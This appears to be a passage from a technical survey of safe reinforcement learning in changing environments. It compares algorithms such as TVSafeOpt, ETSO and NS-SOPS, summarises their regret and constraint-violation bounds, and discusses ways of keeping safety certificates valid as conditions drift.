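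TVSafeOpt suits slow drift better because it allows for change at every step, while a slow drift may never produce a surprise large enough to trigger ETSO. ETSO suits rare, large jumps better, because a TVSafeOpt user who doesn't know when the jump will come has to keep Δ high all the time, which can empty the safe set before the jump happens.

### Budgets that move

In a constrained MDP, both the rewards and the costs may change between episodes. S-OPS can handle arbitrary changes in the rewards but not in the costs. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) allows both to change. It measures the change in the rewards as the total distance, over all episodes, between the actual average rewards and the closest fixed values. It measures the change in the costs the same way, and calls the larger of the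 two totals C.

Their algorithm, NS-SOPS, also widens its confidence intervals. For an action that it has tried n times in a given state, it adds

C/n + C/T

to the margin, where T is the number of episodes. But NS-SOPS is optimistic about costs, so it may play any policy that could be within the budget. A wider interval therefore permits more policies, whereas in TVSafeOpt it permits fewer options. Overestimating C weakens the bound on harm, while overestimating Δ makes exploration more likely to end.

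NS-SOPS keeps exploring even without a certificate, but it may exceed the budget in individual episodes. With high probability, its total regret and total violation over T episodes are both at most of order √T + C, and episodes under the budget don't offset those over it. Ignoring the other factors, the bound for 10,000 episodes with C = 100 is 200, or 0.02 per episode. If the costs differ from their closest fixed values by an average of 0.1 in every episode, C is at least 1,000 over those 10,000 episodes, and the bound per episode stays above 0.1 however long the agent learns.

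This dependence on change is unavoidable in the worst case. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that if the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both average regret and average violation go to zero, where regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the constraints on average over all episodes.

If C is unknown, a second algorithm runs several copies of NS-SOPS with different guesses of C and learns which copy to follow. For 10,000 episodes it needs 14 copies. Its regret and violation stay of the same order, but the user has to know a lower bound on the largest slack of any policy.

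Later work studies the single-state version. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) examines whether the bounds can depend only on changes in the constraints, so that changing rewards don't worsen them. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also derives regret and violation bounds that depend on how much the problem varies. These bounds limit the total violation but don't guarantee that each action is safe.

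### Learning systems that have to adapt

Agents that use neural networks can also forget what they learned earlier. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) compares CPO with a method that protects the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The second method forgot less than CPO but violated the safety constraint heavily. With an added penalty for violations, it was about as safe as CPO and still forgot less. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) treats avoiding forgetting as a necessary first step. It limits only expected harm, and notes that a hard constraint would require the agent never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

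Other researchers change the constraint itself. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods fix their constraints at design time, and later changes can invalidate what the agent has learned about safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) adjusts the limits to current conditions and converts the remaining long-term budget into limits on individual decisions.

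*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) has the agent forecast how much its environment is about to change. The agent divides this forecast by the size of past changes from which it recovered quickly. If the ratio ρ exceeds 1, the agent lowers the highest risk it will accept by λ × (ρ − 1), where λ is a weight. It replaces any action above that limit with the safest permitted one, or with a cautious fallback if none is permitted.

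Tomashevskiy tested this on simulated cars merging into traffic, with ten runs per method. In the 1,000 steps after a change, the violation rate was 6.9 per cent for an ordinary learning agent and 4.4 per cent for the full method. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rates were 7.0 and 4.0 per cent. But the traffic changed every two steps on average, so both periods contained hundreds of further changes. The full method had fewer violations overall, but the results don't show how quickly the agent recovers from any one change. The study also doesn't fully analyse driving performance, so it is unclear how much the extra caution reduces it.

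### Keeping certificates up to date

Control engineers' remedies for turn-off suggest ways to keep a changing safe set from emptying, although none of these sources makes the comparison. One remedy is to perturb the system regularly, and the simplest counterpart in safe exploration is to re-measure points on a schedule. In the example with Δ = 0.2, the agent could use every third trial to re-measure one dependable point and the other trials to explore. A controller can wait to perturb the system until its uncertainty has grown, but a safe explorer has to re-measure the point while it is still certified safe.

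Another remedy Ritschel describes is a cap on uncertainty, which would schedule measurements as they are needed. A safe explorer would have to measure any essential option whose lower bound would otherwise fall too low at the next step. This wastes fewer trials when the system is changing little, but it fails if two unrelated options need measuring at once. Neither remedy helps if the system can change so much in one step that even a new certificate is no longer valid.

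A trusted fallback doesn't need to be renewed if its safety doesn't depend on recent data. A SafeOpt seed is known to be safe only at the start. ETSO's backup controller, however, is supposed to be safe in every condition. The backup trajectory in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* is safe for every parameter value in a known range, and every informative manoeuvre has to rejoin it.

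That framework narrows the range of possible parameter values as it learns, and the parameters are constant. If they drifted within the original range, a backup trajectory computed for the whole range would still be safe, but one computed for a narrower range might not be. The controller would have to widen the range again over time, as TVSafeOpt does with its intervals, or keep a backup trajectory that doesn't rely on what it has learned.
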